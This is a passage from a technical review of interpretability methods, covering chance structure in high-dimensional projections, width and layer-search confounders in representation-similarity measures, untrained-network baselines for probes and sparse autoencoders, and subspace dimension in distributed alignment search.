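The Gaussian serves as the reference because, under suitable conditions, most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian, as Diaconis and Freedman proved in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* (1984). *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives explicit bounds for a given number of points and dimensions. Even data with real structure look like noise in most directions, so a direction that shows two clean clusters seems like a discovery.

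The theorem covers most directions, but a search looks for the exceptions. In *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018) worked out which exceptions exist in structureless Gaussian noise, depending on how the ratio d/n behaves as both d and n grow. If d grows much faster than n, then for any distribution, some projection approximates it. If the ratio settles at a finite value above zero, only some non-Gaussian patterns are possible. If the ratio shrinks to zero, every projection approaches a Gaussian.

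*A Computational Perspective on Projection Pursuit in High Dimensions* (Zhang, Ye and Wang, 2023) describes how to construct the misleading direction. The researcher writes down, as a vector a, the n readings that the plot should show. The direction z has d unknown coordinates and must satisfy n equations, one per example. When d is larger than n, the equations have a solution, z = X(XᵀX)⁻¹a, where the columns of X are the examples.

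The only constraint is that z must have length 1. Producing a chosen pattern takes a z with squared length of about v/(d/n − 1), where v is the pattern's average squared reading, so any pattern with v below d/n − 1 is possible. With 1,000 examples of 4,096-dimensional noise, the limit is about 3.1. Some direction therefore splits the noise into two tight clusters at −1.7 and +1.7, although readings along a typical direction form a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Wider patterns may also be possible, up to a v of about 9. Scale rarely matters to someone reading a plot, and once d exceeds n by a fixed proportion, any shape with finite variance is available after shifting and rescaling.

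When d is smaller than n, there are too many equations to solve them all, but a direction can still satisfy some, arranging a subset of the examples and leaving the rest Gaussian. With twice as many examples as dimensions, a quarter of the examples can follow any pattern with v below 1. The largest possible departure from a bell curve is at most proportional to √((d/n) × log(n/d)), so it shrinks as n grows.

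Two-dimensional plots are no safer. *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) cites a 2019 result by Pires and Branco that when d ≥ n − 1, for any arrangement of points a researcher chooses, some two-dimensional projection of the data matches it, up to stretching, shearing and shifting. A scatter plot of 500 noise activations from a 4,096-wide layer could therefore show a circle or a grid. In *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit*, Zhou and Montanari (2022) prove limits on what projections of noise onto any fixed number of dimensions can show when n/d stays constant.

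Bickel and colleagues found one exception that holds even when d is large. If the direction may use only a number of coordinates that is negligible next to n, all such projections of the noise are Gaussian again. By the covering argument, this is because there are far fewer directions to search. There are about e^51 ways to choose 10 neurons out of 768, and a direction within those 10 has nine free parameters. At ten settings per parameter, log N is about 72, compared with about 1,770 for an unrestricted direction. A cluster that appears along a combination of ten neurons is therefore much stronger evidence of real structure than the same cluster along a combination of 768.

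Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, added pure noise dimensions to data with two genuine but overlapping clusters, then searched for the direction with the lowest excess kurtosis. This statistic is 0 for a Gaussian and reaches its minimum, −2, when the readings form two equal groups with no spread inside either. With an even number n of data points and at least n − 1 noise dimensions, some direction made entirely of noise scores exactly −2 in the sample. No direction in the signal subspace reaches −2 if that subspace has at most n − 2 dimensions. The search then ranks the noise direction above every signal direction, even though a classifier that knows the true distribution could still separate the two groups as well as before.

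When the search fails this way, a second sample shows that the chosen direction is worthless but not which direction is right. Restricting the search helps if the researcher knows a smaller subspace that contains the signal. In the error bound that Grozavescu and Girolami derive, the number of searched dimensions is multiplied by log(3n), much as in the covering argument above. Their simulations suggest that searching more dimensions can do more harm than the bound implies. When they widened the search from 2 dimensions to 32, the signal strength needed to find the right direction grew by a factor of roughly 2.5, while the leading term of the bound predicts a factor of 1.4.

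Prediction error is a poor measure of whether such a search found the right direction. When Grozavescu and Girolami measured success by prediction error instead of by the angle to the true direction, their scaling pattern largely disappeared. With a weak signal, even the correct direction predicts little better than chance, so the prediction error of a wrong direction is only slightly higher.

### How unrelated networks come to look alike

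Comparisons between two networks combine all of these searches, because researchers often look for matching directions in both networks and then keep the best pair of layers. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), the clearest example, takes two representations of the same n inputs and finds one direction in each so that the readings along them correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of directions whose readings are uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

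If two unrelated networks with 768-wide activations are run on the same 1,000 inputs, each direction in either network produces a list of 1,000 readings. Once each list's mean is subtracted, the lists lie in a 999-dimensional space, and each network's lists fill a 768-dimensional subspace of it. The two subspaces must overlap in at least 768 + 768 − 999 = 537 dimensions. For each shared dimension, a direction in one network gives the same mean-subtracted readings as a direction in the other. CCA therefore reports at least 537 perfect correlations between the two unrelated networks.

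*Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016) gives the general rule that, when the mean is not subtracted, the number of forced perfect correlations is the sum of the two widths minus the number of inputs, n. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) points out that these appear whatever the true correlations are, which makes the largest correlation useless. Adding inputs removes the perfect correlations well before it removes the inflation. The table gives the values for two independent sets of 768-dimensional Gaussian noise.

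| Inputs n | Forced perfect correlations | Largest correlation | Average squared correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 537 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.008 |

The last column equals d/(n − 1), the expected R² of a probe on noise, because CCA in effect fits a linear probe on one network to predict each direction of the other.

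Measures that learn no map can have the same problem. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) takes every pair of inputs and compares the inner product of their activations in one network with the inner product in the other. Gröger and colleagues show that its score also rises with width when the networks are unrelated, an effect they call the width confounder. For two independent representations of widths d₁ and d₂, with uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, the squared covariances between the coordinates of one and those of the other add up to an expected

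d₁d₂ / (n − 1).

Each covariance is small, but there are d₁d₂ of them. CKA sums their squares and divides the total by a measure of each network's similarity to itself. For Gaussian noise with n inputs and d coordinates in each network, the result is roughly d/(n + d), or 0.43 for 768 coordinates and 1,000 inputs. The inflation also occurs when the representations are partly similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that for two Gaussian representations with a true CKA of, say, 0.25, the measured value approaches 1 as the width grows and n stays fixed.

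A measure based on neighbours largely avoids the effect. For each input, it lists the ten other inputs with the nearest activations in each network and counts how many appear on both lists. If the networks are unrelated and there are n inputs, each neighbour on one list has a 10/(n − 1) chance of being on the other, which is about 1% for 1,024 inputs, whatever the networks' width.

The depth confounder comes from searching over layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest similarity. With L₁ and L₂ layers there are M = L₁L₂ comparisons. If chance scores have mean μ and tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the expected maximum is at most

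μ + Cσ√(log M),

where C is a constant, and this holds even when the layers resemble each other. Two 48-layer networks have 2,304 pairs of layers and two 12-layer networks have 144, so this allowance for chance is about 25% larger for the deeper networks. Deeper networks also tend to be wider, which raises μ as well.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling which inputs belong together, repeating the entire layer search, and rescaling the real score so that the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores becomes zero. They tested the correction on independent noise with widths from 128 to 2,048 and between 128 and 4,096 inputs. Raw CKA rose with the ratio of width to number of inputs (d/n), while the corrected scores stayed at zero. They then gave two artificial networks between 2 and 128 layers of noise. The maximum score rose with the number of layers, both without correction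 and when they corrected each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum. The trend disappeared only when they repeated the search on shuffled data.

In their tests, the average raw CCA correlation between unrelated representations peaks when the width d is close to the number of inputs n, then declines. Past that point, nearly all the correlations that n inputs allow are already perfect, so adding dimensions lowers the average. A researcher comparing networks of increasing width could therefore see similarity rise and then fall without any change in what the networks share. Width had little effect on SVCCA, a variant that first reduces each network to a fixed number of main directions.

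### Which claims of convergence survived

Gröger and colleagues then used their correction to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, networks' representations converge as the networks become more capable, even when one is trained on images and another on text. The test compared 204 pairs, each with a vision model and a language model, on 1,024 captioned images. Activation width ranged from about a fifth to eight times the number of inputs, so chance similarity could differ greatly from pair to pair.

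The table shows how strongly each similarity measure correlated with the language model's capability. Procrustes distance, which fits the best rotation from one representation to the other, required a lot of computation, so its figures come from fewer models.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a formula that removes width bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
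| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours, 10 per input | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, 100 per input | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs remained more similar than chance on both CKA and neighbours. The correction weakened the evidence that similarity in overall geometry grows with capability, but it hardly changed the evidence that similarity in neighbours does. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They found the same contrast between CKA and neighbours when they compared video models with language models. Their claim that the global trend "largely disappears" is somewhat strong for linear CKA, where the correlation is still clearly positive at 0.45.

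The second row of the table is harder to interpret. Its version of CKA already corrects for width, so most of the fall from 0.65 to −0.01 must come from correcting for the search over layers. Either the search created the trend, or the correction removed a real one.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction can indeed remove it. The chance level of the maximum rises with the effective dimension of the activations. The highest shuffled score can therefore come from a layer with many effective dimensions, while the highest real score comes from another layer where chance similarity is low. Subtracting the shuffled score from the real one then corrects too much, and the excess grows with model size if larger models have more layers with many effective dimensions. For the LLaMA-1 models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85, and Shi and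 colleagues predicted this drop from features of the individual models, without comparing models with each other. When they fixed the layer in advance, at mid depth or at the end, and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, the trend in corrected CKA kept its sign. It is therefore still unclear whether overall geometry converges.

Another objection is that comparing neighbour lists with CKA changes two things at once. Neighbour lists are local and record which inputs are related, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences with the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. Counting the links that two networks share gives a global measure that ignores distances.

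After the same correction, You et al. found that tree overlap exceeded chance for all 204 pairs and generally grew with capability. They then also required the lengths of shared links to agree. When a 1% mismatch in length cut a link's weight to about a third, only around 6% of the original score remained for both neighbours and trees. They conclude that relations between inputs converge at both scales, but that distances converge much less.

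The global half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of the links that the networks share. Tree overlap therefore mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour comparison, which helps explain why You and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.968 between the two measures. The networks share more of the other links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that these shared links become more common in larger models.

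Agreement on neighbours survived all of these corrections, but its size depends on the number of inputs. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap collapses on larger sets of inputs if the number of neighbours stays the same. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to the measure requiring agreement on finer distinctions, because an input's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it among 100,000 inputs than among 1,000. In their tests with sentence encoders, the overlap stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of inputs.

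## Find out what an untrained network already offers

Shuffling the labels shows how well a map scores when the activations are unrelated to the concept. For many claims that baseline is too low, because activations carry information about the input even before training, as they did in the BERT network with random weights. When a probe beats shuffled labels, its score may therefore reflect information the network learned or information that was already there before training.

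### Random units can make a problem linear

The exclusive-or of two bits, p and q, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No linear probe on p and q can compute it. Any weighted sum f of p and q plus a constant satisfies f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0), but computing exclusive-or would require the left side to be negative and the right side to be positive.

Now pass the bits through three units with arbitrary weights, each of which outputs zero in place of a negative number:

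- U1 = max(0, 0.8p + 0.5q − 0.6)
- U2 = max(0, −0.7p + 0.9q + 0.1)
- U3 = max(0, 0.6p − 0.4q + 0.3)

| p, q | U1 | U2 | U3 | 2·U2 + 2·U3 − U1 − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The readout in the last column is linear in the three units and is positive exactly when exclusive-or is 1. Only the readout is specific to the task.

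Some random draws fail because a unit whose sum stays positive on all four inputs is linear there, and one whose sum stays negative outputs zero on all of them. Extra units make failure less likely. Three random cosine units of the form cos(ap + bq + c), together with a constant, can fit all 16 labellings of the four inputs with probability 1.

The probe computes exclusive-or correctly on all four possible inputs, using an untrained layer. No new data could show it to be wrong, so it is not the kind of accidental fit that Cover's theorem counts.

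### How many random units a target needs

In 2007, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht showed that a layer of random units can approximate a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. As the layer gets wider, the inner product of two inputs' activations approaches the kernel's value. A linear readout can then approximate any function in the broad class that the kernel defines.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, work out what this means for probes. Suppose the target is a weighted average of the outputs of all the units that the random draw could have produced. A layer contains only d of these units, but a readout can give each of them the weight it has in the full average. The result is a sample average, like an opinion poll, and its expected squared error falls in proportion to 1/d. With probability at least 1 −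 δ, some readout has a mean squared error of at most ε once

d ≥ B²R² / (εδ),

where B is the largest output a unit can have and R² is the average squared weight in the most economical formula for the target. For several targets, the required width is multiplied by their number.

R² depends on how complicated the target is. With 20 input bits coded as −1 and 1, and cosine units whose Gaussian weights are scaled to suit the target, R² is about 53 for reading out one bit and about 670 for the exclusive-or of two bits. It is above one million for the parity of all 20 bits (whether the number of ones is odd). The formula gives a sufficient width, and a smaller one may also work. Still, an untrained network is a strong baseline for simple functions of the input and a weak one for complicated functions.

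Each layer of a deep network also has to pass the input on to the next. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) tested nine image-recognition networks to see how well a linear decoder could reconstruct a layer's input, either image patches or features. At any depth, reconstruction was nearly perfect when the layer had more output channels than its input had substantial directions of variation, and it got worse as layers compressed their input more. The difference between trained and random weights varied by architecture. Much of what survives a layer therefore depends on the layer's shape, which is the same in an untrained copy.

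### Probing trained and untrained image networks

Theory leaves open whether networks of ordinary width are wide enough. Kutluozen and colleagues first checked this in a simulation. They drew random pairs of numbers and passed each pair through 256 fixed cosine units, then through a small network between 4 and 1,024 units wide. They then trained a linear probe to recover the pair. With random weights in the small network, the probe's R² rose steadily with width and was close to 1 by about 100 units. Above that width, R² was as high with random weights as with a network trained to output the pair.

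They then studied real image networks and built 10,000 drawn scenes in each of two visual styles. Each scene contains four people and two animals, and the probe had to predict their 12 position coordinates. The table gives the probe's R² on held-out scenes.

| Network | Width d | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 384 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| DINOv3, base | 768 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| DINOv3, large | 1,024 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
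| CLIP, base | 768 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

For the DINOv3 networks, which learn from images without labels, the untrained score rises with size while the trained score barely changes. Width alone doesn't explain the rise, because CLIP is as wide as the base DINOv3 and its untrained score is much lower. For ResNet-50, the untrained network scores slightly higher than the trained one. Kutluozen and colleagues left ResNet-50 out of their counts because its normalisation layers kept their untrained settings.

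A further control, a linear probe on the raw pixels of images shrunk to 32 × 32, reached an R² of 0.995. The positions were already linearly decodable from the pixels, so a high score at a later layer does not show that the network computed them.

The probe on the untrained network also needs its own tuning. Kutluozen and colleagues initially used the same penalty on large weights for every probe, and the untrained base DINOv3 scored 0.33. Its activations have far less variance than those of the trained network, so the same penalty constrained its probe much more. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised the untrained score from 0.33 to 0.66 and the trained score from 0.88 to 0.91. More than half of the original gap therefore came from the probe's settings. The trained network kept a clear advantage on the animals, which are small and hard to read from random features.

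### Better evidence than probe accuracy

Kutluozen and colleagues recommend reporting three more measurements alongside a probe's score. The main one, reverse predictivity, measures how well the variables predict the activations. Suppose 12 of 768 coordinates hold the 12 positions and the other 756 vary just as much for unrelated reasons. A probe recovers the positions with an R² of 1, but the positions account for only 12/768, or 1.6%, of the variance in the activations.

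Reverse predictivity has a ceiling, because 12 variables can explain at most as much variance as the activation's 12 main directions contain. The share of this ceiling that the variables reach is easier to compare across networks than the raw score. Spectral concentration, another of the three measurements, is how much of the variation along each of those main directions is linear in the variables. The third measurement is whether a probe trained under one condition works under another.

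In the simulation with 1,024 units, all the networks had a probe R² of 1.00, but the other measurements differed:

| Network | Reverse R² | Probe R² outside the training range |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, with a penalty on large weights | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Trained, without the penalty | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Untrained | about 0.2 | 0.89 |

The penalty probably matters because a readout needs large weights to recover a variable from a low-variance direction. Testing outside the training range separated trained from untrained networks well at small widths, but much less well at this width. Spectral concentration also separated them less well as width grew, because the untrained network's score rose from 0.16 at 4 units to 0.71 at 1,024.

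On the drawn scenes, the trained base DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.19 (31% of its ceiling), while the untrained version had 0.02 (4%). On photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, trained DINOv3 and CLIP networks reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling, and untrained ones reached 7% to 11%. Probes fitted on one style of drawing also transferred better to the other style in the trained DINOv3 than in the untrained one. The correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.46 with training and 0.10 without. For CLIP, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.34 with training and 0.31 without.

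An untrained network can also score higher than a trained one on reverse predictivity. On dSprites, a set of simple shapes on a plain background, the untrained DINOv3 scored 0.61 and the trained one 0.09. In such images, the position and size of one object account for much of the variation between pixels, and a random network that stays close to its input preserves that variation. The result can depend on how the researcher codes the variables. Recoding them changed which network scored higher in two of six comparisons between trained and untrained transformers.

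A low reverse score is also weak evidence that a network doesn't represent or use a variable. The score is low when the variable takes up little of the activation's variance, and a network that represents many things has to divide its variance among them. In the DINOv3 family, the positions were easier to read from larger networks but took up a smaller share of the variance. A network may also rely heavily on a low-variance direction. The score can therefore support claims about what dominates a representation, but claims about what the network uses require an intervention.

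### Language models and the choice of what to randomise

Researchers who probe language representations have known about this problem for years. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Conneau and colleagues (2018) and by Hewitt and Manning (2019) in which linear and structural probes recovered linguistic information from randomised sentence representations with surprisingly high accuracy. Structural probes are used to recover a sentence's grammatical tree from the distances between its words' representations.

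Méloux and colleagues trained the same probe on a pretrained network and on 100 randomised copies, then counted how often a copy scored at least as well. For sentiment in film reviews, the probe beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, but its score did not differ significantly from the randomised networks' scores at any layer. Most of the probe's accuracy came from the words alone. The later layers did show an upward trend, so the result does not rule out that BERT adds something.

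For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only BERT's middle layers scored significantly above the randomised copies. Again, the identity of each word provides much of the information. Comparing accuracy with that of randomised networks isolates what the trained layers contribute, whereas comparing it with guessing also counts what word identity provides.

The choice of which parts of a network to randomise determines what the comparison can show. In a third experiment, Méloux and colleagues predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. They kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. R² fell to about 0.38 after the random layers, and was clearly higher than that after the trained layers. Training had therefore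 put geographic information into the embeddings, and the trained later layers preserved or improved it. If the researchers had also randomised the embeddings, they would have measured the contributions of the embeddings and the later layers together.

The same question arises for DAS and for nonlinear maps, both of which can score well on untrained networks.

### Sparse autoencoders find readable features in random transformers

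A researcher trains a probe to find a direction for a concept chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions without labels, and the researcher then looks for concepts among them. Its encoder turns each activation into a long list of numbers called latents, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder stores one direction per latent and rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active latents. The dictionary often has tens of thousands of entries, so the researcher has many candidate directions to match to any concept.

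In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. To score a latent, they gave a language model passages in which the latent was active and had it describe what the passages had in common. The model then used this description to judge whether markings in other passages correctly showed where the latent was active.

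In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped across the layers. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained network a new random embedding each time a token occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the high scores arise because even a randomised network gives a token the same embedding every time, so a latent can learn to respond to that token and a language model can easily describe the latent.

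Dictionary size does not seem to be the main cause. In the one-billion-parameter model, description scores stayed similar when the number of latents was cut from 64 times the width to twice the width and fewer were allowed to be active at once. A better explanation is that the sparse structure comes from language. If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of many, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of equally few transformed directions, which an autoencoder can still find. In small simulations, random networks even seemed to make their inputs sparser.

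In the smallest Pythia models, however, the randomised networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues in which description scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Randomising the transformer tests whether the features depend on what the network learned. Another control keeps the trained transformer and randomises part of the autoencoder, to test whether the dictionary had to learn anything. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran this control on Gemma-2-2B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. At layer 12, the model's activations have 2,304 coordinates, and the autoencoders had 73,728 latents. The table gives the results for one common type of autoencoder, averaged over three seeds.

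| Version | Explained variance | Accuracy of the best single latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept close to its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The accuracy column shows how well a single latent predicts a concept such as a review's sentiment; guessing would score 0.50. To measure editing, Korznikov and colleagues copied latents from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language its people speak. Descriptions of the latents scored 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for the version whose decoder stayed near its random starting values. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

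Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders. For their headline figures, they take the best baseline for each measurement, 0.69 from the random decoder and 0.73 from the nearly random one, but no single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every measurement. Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in 41 of 60 comparisons of single-latent accuracy and editing.

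Some of the baselines are also less random than their names suggest. A single latent's accuracy depends only on the encoder, and the baseline with a random decoder still has a fully trained encoder. The baseline with a random encoder is the fairer test. Its accuracy is 0.64, which gives it about 60% of the trained version's gain over guessing.

The decoder that stays close to its random start can also learn a good deal. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows a learned component of up to 0.6 of its length. The direction can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the maximum learned component to 0.31, yet the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. This small drop is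 stronger evidence for the paper's argument than the headline comparison.

The editing score averages success at changing one fact with success at preserving others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 just by preserving the other facts. The random decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to the score for having no effect. At layer 19, even the fully trained autoencoder scored only 0.51, so that test could hardly have separated good features from bad ones.

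Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a dictionary of this size will contain some latents that match a concept by chance. A rough calculation supports this only in part. The closest of 73,728 random directions to a given direction has an expected similarity of about 0.09. If activations varied equally in every direction, two groups would have to lie about eight standard deviations apart for that latent to separate them with 64% accuracy. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so many random latents pick up the same strong differences. This probably contributes more to the matches than the number of latents does.

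### When a score cannot separate good features from bad

If trained and random systems get the same score, the score cannot show that the features reflect learning. The trained features may still be meaningful, because two dictionaries can get the same score for different reasons. Heap and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude that trained features are meaningless, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

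Korznikov and colleagues demonstrated the difference with artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding about 20 of them in varying amounts. Some directions appeared much more often than others, as in real data. Four types of autoencoder all explained about 71% of the variance. One recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, mainly the most frequent ones. Comparing explained variance therefore did not reveal that one autoencoder was better than the others.

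Heap and colleagues found a similar hidden difference in language models when they measured how many tokens activate each latent. In the trained networks, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while most latents in the randomised networks still responded to only one token or a few. One latent in an untrained network responded to the word "trainers", whether the text was about coaches, training equipment or shoes. Some latents in the trained network responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, but in the randomised networks, latents that responded to more tokens generally had worse descriptions.

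A concept that can't be identified from any single token is therefore a better test. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 chess study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which sparse autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

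## Check how intervention results change with subspace dimension

Researchers using distributed alignment search (DAS) must choose the subspace dimension k before training, so they usually try several values and compare the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). IIA may rise with k because a larger subspace holds more of the variable. It may also rise because a larger swap copies more of everything else from the source into the base. The scores at the two ends of the range of k help distinguish these explanations, and researchers can often work out those scores without training anything.

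### Swapping nothing and swapping everything

When k is 0, the swap changes nothing, so the network gives its normal answer to the base. When k equals the width d, the patched activation b + P(s − b) is s. If everything the later layers receive passes through this activation, the network gives its normal answer to the source, whatever the rotation. IIA at k = d is then the share of pairs for which that answer matches the hypothesis's prediction.

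Take the two-neuron network that answers True only when p and q are both 1, and the hypothesis that it stores p along one direction. Over its 16 base-source pairs, the scores are:

| Dimensions swapped | Answer the network gives | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The base's own answer | 75% |
| 1 (the direction that stores p) | The answer for the source's p and the base's q | 100% |
| 2 (the whole state) | The source's own answer | 75% |

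The correct alignment scores higher than both ends. This also holds for the equality task, in which a network compares the relation within one pair of objects with the relation within another. If the swap should transfer only the left relation, the predicted answer depends on the source's left relation and the base's right relation. Copying everything produces the source's own answer, which matches the predicted answer only when the two inputs have the same right relation. If equal and unequal pairs are equally common, this happens half the time, so copying everything scores 0.50 and cannot explain a score near 1.00 at a large k.

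Some hypotheses score 100% if the intervention copies everything from the source. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They used DAS to test whether each layer stored a single number, the sum of two, or the sum of all three. If the variable is the full sum, the predicted output is always the source's answer. With k = 256, this hypothesis, which they call the trivial model, had perfect IIA at every layer, including the first four, where the tests for single numbers suggested that the model had not yet added anything.

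Their result also shows that a swap can act like whole-state patching even when k is much smaller than d. This happens when the subspace contains all the differences between sources and bases. Each token has 768 coordinates, but the inputs vary in far fewer directions. Before the model mixes information between tokens, three numbers with ten possible values each can move the activations along at most 27 directions, so a 256-dimensional subspace can contain them all. Pîslar and colleagues found stable results at k = 64, 128 and 256, which suggests that the choice among those values matters little, but they didn't test smaller subspaces.

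When a swap is made at a single token in a transformer, the other tokens still carry information from the base input. So even swapping all d dimensions (k = d) may fail to reproduce the source's answer, and the researcher has to patch the whole state to find the limit.

### The first dimension sweeps

Geiger and colleagues varied k, the number of dimensions for each variable, in networks trained on the equality task. The table gives IIA at the first layer.

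| Width d | k | Both relations | Left relation only | Identity of the first object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

The score is already 0.88 with one direction per relation, and more directions raise it to 1.00. The last column is a useful control because the same search with the same k fails for the hypothesis that the network stores the first object. Extra dimensions evidently don't raise the score of every hypothesis.

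The largest subspaces are also a hard test. With two relations and k = 8, the two subspaces fill all 16 dimensions. In some training examples, the left relation comes from one source and the right relation from another, so the intervention replaces everything from the base. The rotation therefore has to divide the whole layer into two halves that work independently. At deeper layers, it couldn't separate the relations at any k. IIA for both relations was at most 0.67 at the second layer and 0.53 at the third, probably because the network had already combined the relations into an answer.

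All these scores come from the training pairs, but this hardly matters for the equality task. Dividing 16 dimensions into two halves leaves 64 free parameters, and there were 640,000 training pairs. By the covering argument with ten settings per parameter, accidental fit can add only about one percentage point.

The second experiment is less well protected against spurious structure. Geiger and colleagues took a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and looked for two variables: whether the sentences contain a negation, and whether one key word entails the other. They swapped parts of the 768-coordinate activation of a special token that the classifier reads.

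| k per variable | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 128 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 256 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

At k = 256, choosing the two subspaces involves 196,608 free parameters, about eight for each of the 24,000 training examples. The covering argument then allows an accidental gain of more than 100 percentage points, so it can't rule out an accidental fit. Geiger and colleagues created 1,920 separate test examples, but the table gives the training scores. The best evidence against a purely accidental fit comes from the columns for layers 7 and 11, where the search had just as much freedom but stalled at 0.67 in one and fell to 0.86 in the other.

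The paper's brute-force baseline, which searches groups of individual neurons without a rotation, can't settle the question because its nine scores for BERT are identical to its nine for the equality network. Two different networks are unlikely to produce the same nine scores, so one set is probably a copying error.

### Letting training choose k

Running DAS separately for every k is expensive, since an activation with 1,024 coordinates would need 1,024 searches. Boundless DAS, the version that Wu and colleagues built for Alpaca, learns k along with the rotation. It gives each rotated coordinate i a weight between 0 and 1,

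mᵢ = σ((i − b₁)/β) × σ((b₂ − i)/β),

where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The weight is close to 1 between the boundaries b₁ and b₂ and close to 0 outside them. The swap replaces each coordinate of the base with a mixture, (1 − mᵢ) times the base's value plus mᵢ times the source's. Because the mixture changes smoothly when a boundary moves, gradient descent can adjust the boundaries.

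The temperature β controls how sharp the boundaries are. If b₁ is 0, b₂ is 300 and β is 20, coordinates 260, 300 and 340 have weights of 0.88, 0.5 and 0.12. Training gradually lowers β, and at β = 1 the weights of coordinates 260 and 340 are practically 1 and 0. For the final evaluation, Wu and colleagues round every weight to 0 or 1, and k is the number of ones.

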